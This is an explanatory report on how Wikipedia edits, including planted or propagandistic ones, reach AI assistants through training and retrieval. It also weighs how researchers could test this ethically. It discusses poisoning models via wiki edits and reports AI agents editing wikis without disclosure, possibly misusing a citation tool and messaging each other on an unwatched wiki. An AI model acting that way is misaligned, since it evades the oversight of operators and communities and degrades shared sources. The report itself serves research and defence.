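Another problem is that the 125 edits would make up a much smaller share of a large model's training data than the project's documents did in the main test, where they were half the extra training documents. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, on a collection of 499 billion tokens (words or parts of words), according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025). If each edit contained 200 tokens, all 125 would make up about one part in 20 million of that collection.

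The researchers argue that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in the largest commercial models, because developers give Wikipedia extra weight in training and other websites carry many of the same facts. But the extra weight would make up very little of the difference between half the documents and one part in 20 million. And a model could have learned the same facts from those other websites without the edits. The tests therefore don't support the researchers' conclusion that the project has already shaped how leading models handle animal welfare.

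The tests also didn't cover live retrieval, since the models didn't search for anything. An assistant that opened the McDonald's article would receive the added section immediately, whatever it had learned in training, but might not mention it. The tests don't show that the edits last either, because the researchers used the text directly and would have got the same results if volunteers had reverted every edit. The project is unusual mainly because its edits have led researchers to openly recommend Wikipedia as a low-cost way for advocacy groups to influence AI.

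### Governments and the Pravda network

Government staff have edited Wikipedia too. In 2006, journalists reported that congressional staff had edited articles about members of the United States Congress. A year later, a public tool called WikiScanner matched anonymous editors' IP addresses to the organisations that used them. Most of the edits it found were minor or harmless, so an edit from a government office isn't necessarily propaganda. Temporary accounts now hide those addresses, so a similar tool would be much harder to build for new edits.

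A more recent concern is the Pravda network, hundreds of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material, often in machine translation. The European Union has sanctioned the company that runs it. As of March 2026, the network's main sources were Russian state-sponsored outlets such as TASS and RT, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026). A footnote citing one of these websites may therefore lead to text from a sanctioned outlet under another name.

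DFRLab, a research group that studies online manipulation, worked with the Finnish company CheckFirst to count Wikipedia links to the network. In its 2025 report, DFRLab counted 1,907 links on 1,672 pages in 44 languages. Russian Wikipedia had 922 and Ukrainian Wikipedia had 580, together almost four fifths of the total. English Wikipedia had 133.

DFRLab describes the links as a way of laundering Russian content and sees signs of coordination, but its count doesn't show who added them or why. Most led to a Crimean news site, the oldest part of the network. An editor writing about a local official might cite that site without knowing who ran it. On Ukrainian Wikipedia, many of the articles with such links documented Russian military losses, which a Kremlin campaign would be unlikely to promote. A sentence that cites one of these links also isn't necessarily false.

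ISD, a research organisation that studies disinformation and extremism, argues that any web page that links to the network gives it more reach, even if the page refutes the network's claims. That is a reasonable concern about search rankings, but the text an AI assistant reads in a refutation is very different from the text in an endorsement.

Whether such links are removed probably depends on each Wikipedia edition's rules, and a ban on one edition evidently leaves many links on others. In December 2019, English Wikipedia's editors banned two pro-Kremlin outlets, South Front and News Front, as sources. European-Security's *Pro-Kremlin Disinformation Outlets Referenced by Hundreds of Wikipedia Articles* examines links to four outlets, including those two, and counts 136 articles in Russian, 70 in Arabic and 52 in Spanish. Links found on one date can't show how long such links last.

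DFRLab also asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini about material from the Pravda network. None warned users about it, and Gemini repeated an unverified claim that EU leaders had rejected an initiative on military aid to Ukraine. Chatbots can find the network's websites directly, so the test doesn't show that the material reached them through Wikipedia. All four products have also changed a lot since early 2025.

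### AI agents as editors

Some of Wikipedia's newest unauthorised editors are AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation announced that it had found edits by agents it believed OpenAI had run. Bots may edit Wikipedia if their operators disclose them and the community approves, but nobody had followed those rules for these agents. OpenAI didn't respond to a reporter's request for comment.

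These edits are weak evidence of any attempt to influence AI answers. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the Foundation's statement that none were on pages general readers see and almost all were tests. A few were potentially malicious, but they were apparently meant to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other websites.

Agents made far more edits on DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that they made more than 15,000 in about two months, using its pages to exchange messages with each other. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The agents were not planting facts for readers, but the case shows how much text agents can add to a wiki that few people watch.

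In another case, Wikipedia's editors blocked an AI agent called TomWikiAssist, and its operator called the ban an overreaction. The agent wrote about its treatment, but Gizmodo reported that the operator admitted he "might have suggested" the subject. Something an agent publishes may therefore have been its operator's idea.

In March 2026 Wikipedia restricted the use of language models to write or rewrite articles. Data Phoenix describes a flood of AI-generated drafts facing volunteers, some gibberish and others plausible but containing invented facts. The restriction gives editors a reason to remove such text without disproving every sentence. It doesn't help with a selective paragraph that a paid consultant has written by hand and supported with genuine sources.

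## Can researchers test this without planting false edits?

Researchers can test most of the steps between a wiki page and an assistant's answer without planting false edits. They can measure how quickly assistants pick up ordinary edits and reverts, and privately test how a model responds to altered text. Only a false edit to a live page tests patrolling, crawling and the answer together, but Wikipedia forbids such tests, and copies of the error may remain elsewhere after the page is corrected.

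### The case for planting errors

Suppose a researcher changes Tarnbrook's founding year from 1968 to 1958, asks several assistants about it every hour, and records when a volunteer restores 1968 and when each assistant stops giving 1958. The researcher knows from the start that the edit is false, so the study can count it even if nobody else ever notices it, which isn't possible with page histories alone.

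The test also measures the steps together, so researchers don't have to combine a removal rate from one study with a repetition rate from another. And it works on commercial assistants, which Zhang and colleagues could study only through their citations.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* rejects planting errors as unethical, though it calls this the most accurate way to measure how long they take to be removed. A supporter of planting errors might reply that vandals damage Wikipedia constantly, so a few dozen mild errors would add little to the problem, and that the results could help AI companies correct their answers sooner.

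### The case against

Planting false edits could harm readers. Wikipedia's guideline on hoaxes lists public embarrassment, reprinted books and lost marks on school assignments among the effects of disinformation on the site, and warns that false medical information could injure or kill someone. Planted edits would also make more work for volunteers. Bots and editors revert most damage quickly, but the Community Data Science Collective, a research group, points out that this takes volunteers' time. The fact that vandals already make false edits is a poor excuse for researchers to add more, since the same people have to clean up after both.

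Consent is harder to arrange than in most experiments. P2P Foundation's *Wikipedia and Research Ethics* cites a concern from a researcher named Herring that people who know about a study may change the behaviour it is meant to document. For example, a patroller who expects a false date in the Tarnbrook article will look for it. Some Wikipedia editors have asked researchers to leave them out of experiments, but a researcher who plants an error can't honour that request without knowing who will find it.

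Magnus's first test shows how easily testing a website can turn into testing a person. After an editor removed his first false claim about John Stuart Mill, Magnus added a second to see how diligent that editor was. The editor hadn't agreed to take part and, judging by the warnings, thought the claims came from a vandal.

### What Wikipedia allows

English Wikipedia's "What Wikipedia is not" policy allows research that analyses articles but bans projects that harm them, "even temporarily", and offenders can lose their editing privileges. Under the policy, researchers should discuss a potentially controversial project on the Village pump, a public discussion page, before they start. That includes any project that directly changes articles, because editors should be there mainly to improve the encyclopedia. A researcher who added only true facts, to see how fast assistants picked them up, would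 therefore also need to discuss the plan first.

Wikipedia's hoax guideline tells people not to add disinformation to test whether the site can detect it. It recommends looking for existing errors, checking how long they have stood, and correcting them.

Some people have argued for exceptions. Social scientists use "breaching experiment" to mean a test that deliberately breaks a rule to see how others react. In January 2010 the user Privatemusings started a page, *Wikimedia Ethics/Ethical Breaching Experiments* (2010), to discuss whether such tests could be ethical on Wikimedia's sites. The proposed definition required an experiment to cause no harm and produce useful results, even if it broke the rule against disrupting Wikipedia to make a point. A conference panel that year, *Academic Researchers in Wikimedia Communities* (2010), also asked whether tests of the response to vandalism had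 any value. The "no harm" condition would be hard to meet with a planted error, since somebody may read it before anyone removes it.

The Wikimedia Foundation's advice to researchers is mostly about other problems. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* covers how to study neutrality. In UTS's *Wikipedia is built on a “neutral point of view”* (2025), a researcher who has studied Wikipedia for more than 15 years objected that its draft told researchers what to study and how to interpret their results. A paper on ethics by three Foundation staff and an outside academic, in Zimmer, Vitak and colleagues' *AoIR Ethics in Action* (2025), says that Wikipedia has no central framework for researchers. The paper advises them to follow the site's policies, describe their project on a public page, and avoid publishing usernames without consent.

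### Magnus's limits, now that machines copy pages

Magnus tried to limit the harm by choosing mostly harmless claims and planning to remove any that remained after 48 hours. The Scholarly Kitchen's *48 hours on wikipedia* (2008) noted that he also kept to famous and semi-famous philosophers. All of them were dead, so no living person could be harmed by a false biography.

Harmless claims can still spread. In 2008 a 17-year-old student added an invented nickname, "Brazilian aardvark", to the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, as a private joke. The nickname stayed there for six years and spread to hundreds of websites, several newspapers and some university press books. Not all of Magnus's claims were entirely harmless, either. One was that the philosopher Baruch Spinoza sold stolen jewellery.

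Setting a fixed end date is safer than setting none. According to the Signpost, one of the students behind the Amelia Bedelia claim said that they, too, wanted to see how quickly Wikipedia's editors would remove it. The claim stayed up for years, until another of the students wrote about it in the Daily Dot, an online newspaper. Magnus's limit wasn't exact, though, since the claim about Hume was still up after almost 52 hours.

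The larger problem is that removing the text from Wikipedia no longer removes it everywhere. After 48 hours, 21 of the 36 claims were still up. Under the simple crawler model used earlier, a search engine that visits each page about once a day would have copied about 18 of them (86%) and kept each for about another day after the cleanup. One that visits weekly would have copied about five and kept each for another week on average. A full-history dump would contain all 36 claims, including one that an editor reverted after two minutes, unless an administrator had hidden them.

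A one-hour limit would cut the chance of capture by the daily crawler to about 4%. But only six of Magnus's 15 reverts came within an hour, so the test would end before most of the removals it was meant to measure. Researchers would also learn little about capture, because the limit would prevent most of it.

Magnus repeated the test in 2023, when chatbots were popular. In a blog post, *It took me years to write it* (2023), he says he considered comparing the old panic about Wikipedia with the new one about generative AI. His results cover how Wikipedia's editors responded and include no figure for what assistants copied.

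### The Reddit persuasion experiment

An experiment on Reddit met strong opposition for similar reasons. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested how persuasive AI-written comments were by posting more than 1,700 of them on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Some of the accounts posed as people with relevant experience, such as a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and its moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards.

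The researchers argued that the question was important, that they had checked each comment for harm, and that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic. Someone defending planted wiki errors would probably make similar arguments. The moderators complained to the university and told the forum's members about the test, which angered many of them. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university's ethics committee formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

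The Reddit accounts lied about who they were to people in conversation with them, which many would find worse than planting a wrong founding year. But the forum's members could at least learn afterwards what had happened, while someone who got 1958 from an assistant would probably never hear that it came from an experiment. The reaction suggests that checking each item for harm won't satisfy a community that had no say, though it doesn't settle the ethical question.

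### What other designs can measure

| Design | Removal by volunteers | Copying by crawlers | Use in answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False edit on a live wiki | Yes | Yes | Yes | Misleads people and breaks the rules |
| Page histories | Yes, for noticed errors | No | No | Misses errors nobody caught |
| Substitution during retrieval | No | No | Yes | Needs access to the assistant's retrieval |
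| Private wiki | No | Yes, for that site | Partly | Crawlers may treat it differently from Wikipedia |
| Replay of past vandalism | Bots and filters only | No | Yes | Uses only false edits that somebody caught |
| Tracking ordinary edits | Yes, for noticed errors | Yes | Partly | True updates may not behave like false claims |

Page histories are the safest source. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* used them, although this made its removal times less accurate. Researchers could also follow the hoax guideline's suggestion to find and correct errors already in Wikipedia. For example, they could check 2,000 founding years against company registers, find when each wrong one entered its article, and then correct it. This would catch errors that no editor had noticed, but it would over-represent long-lived ones, because an error that lasts two years is about 730 times as likely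 to be there on the day of the check as one that lasts a day.

**Substitution during retrieval**, the method Zhang and colleagues used, tests what an assistant does with false text after a search returns the page. It does not test whether the text would have survived patrol or reached a search index. An assistant's maker could run the same test on its own commercial product and check which revisions its crawler had stored, but outsiders depend on the company to do this and publish the results.

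**A private wiki** gives researchers the server logs that Wikipedia's editors don't have. They could publish a page with a true but changing statement, such as its own version number, and raise the number every hour. An assistant that gives version 412 must have a copy from that hour. The dataset study used a similar approach for image collections. The researchers bought six expired web domains that the collections still listed, answered every image request with an error message, and could count the requests. But a new wiki has almost no editors checking changes, and crawlers may visit it much less often than Wikipedia.

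**Replay** means showing a model an old false revision in place of the current page. It uses errors that real people made rather than ones a researcher or a language model invented. Stanford SNAP publishes a small set of hoaxes that have public copies. However, a model's training data may include discussion of a famous hoax, and today's web may contain corrections that didn't exist when the hoax was live. Researchers can also run bots and filters on old edits offline, but volunteers can't patrol those edits again as if they were new.

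### Tracking ordinary edits through live assistants

Tracking other people's edits comes closest to a live test. People change thousands of facts on Wikipedia every day, and researchers can check assistants' answers for these changes without editing anything themselves. Nobody seems to have published a large study of this kind. Such a study could use two samples.

One sample would consist of new edits that change a checkable fact, such as a company's chief executive or a football club's stadium. Researchers would log 8,000 of them, assign 1,000 to each of eight intervals from five minutes to a month, and ask assistants about each edit when its interval had passed. They should ask each assistant only once about each edit, because a question may prompt it to fetch the page and save a new copy, which would distort later answers. At each interval, half the questions could name the Wikipedia article,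 to test whether the assistant has the new text, and half could ask about the fact in the ordinary way, to test whether the assistant uses that text. Each group of 500 would give a percentage accurate to within about four points. Testing three assistants would take 24,000 questions.

The results would give a pickup curve, F(t), the share of edits that have reached an assistant's copy after time t. If crawlers treat true and false text alike, the same curve gives the chance of capturing a false edit:

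P(capture, given survival time S) = F(S)

For example, if 30% of updates reach the copy within six hours, a false edit that lasts six hours has about a 30% chance of capture. Averaging F(S) over measured survival times gives an overall capture rate. The earlier estimate that a crawler would copy between 7% and 25% of eventually reverted edits assumed one visit a day, and a measured curve would replace that assumption.

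The other sample would consist of natural reverts. As soon as an editor reverts a false claim, the researchers would ask assistants about it. An assistant that still gives the false version and cites the article is probably using a captured copy, because the live page is already correct. Asking about other reverts after a day, a week and a month would show how long such copies last. If 40% of answers are false just after the revert and 20% are false a day later, the median correction delay is about one day.

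Many reverts remove honest edits or settle disagreements, so people would have to check which ones removed something false. The sample should also include extra reverts of edits that lasted for hours or days, because a crawler that visits each page once a day would capture only about seven of every 1,000 edits that last ten minutes.

The study would still raise some ethical questions. It would test assistants, but each logged edit is tied to an editor, so the researchers should publish totals rather than usernames. If they find a false claim that is still on the page, they should correct it, even though they then can't measure how long it would have survived. They can record that it lasted at least until the correction.

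### When true updates are a poor stand-in

The main weakness of the pickup curve is that it comes mostly from true updates. When a company appoints a new chief executive, news sites report it, the company updates its own website, and search engines may visit these pages sooner. An assistant can then give the right name without having read Wikipedia. A false edit that changes Tarnbrook's founding year to 1958 doesn't prompt news reports or updates to other sites, and other pages may contradict it. A company that uses revert-risk scores might also hold back an edit from a new account but accept the same kind of edit from an experienced editor.

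These differences affect answers more than copying. A crawler that stores whole pages will copy whichever year is on the page when it visits, right or wrong. But an assistant that compares sources may accept a true update and reject a false claim, so a high pickup rate for true facts could overstate how often it would repeat errors.

False edits that editors have already reverted offer a partial check on whether true updates are a good guide to how often assistants pick up false claims. Researchers could compare false edits that lasted six hours with true updates of the same age, on pages with similar traffic and by editors with similar records. If assistants had picked up 30% of the true updates but only 10% of the false claims, the true updates would be a poor guide. Even a close match would cover only false claims that somebody noticed. Those that nobody has questioned would still be counted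 as true updates.
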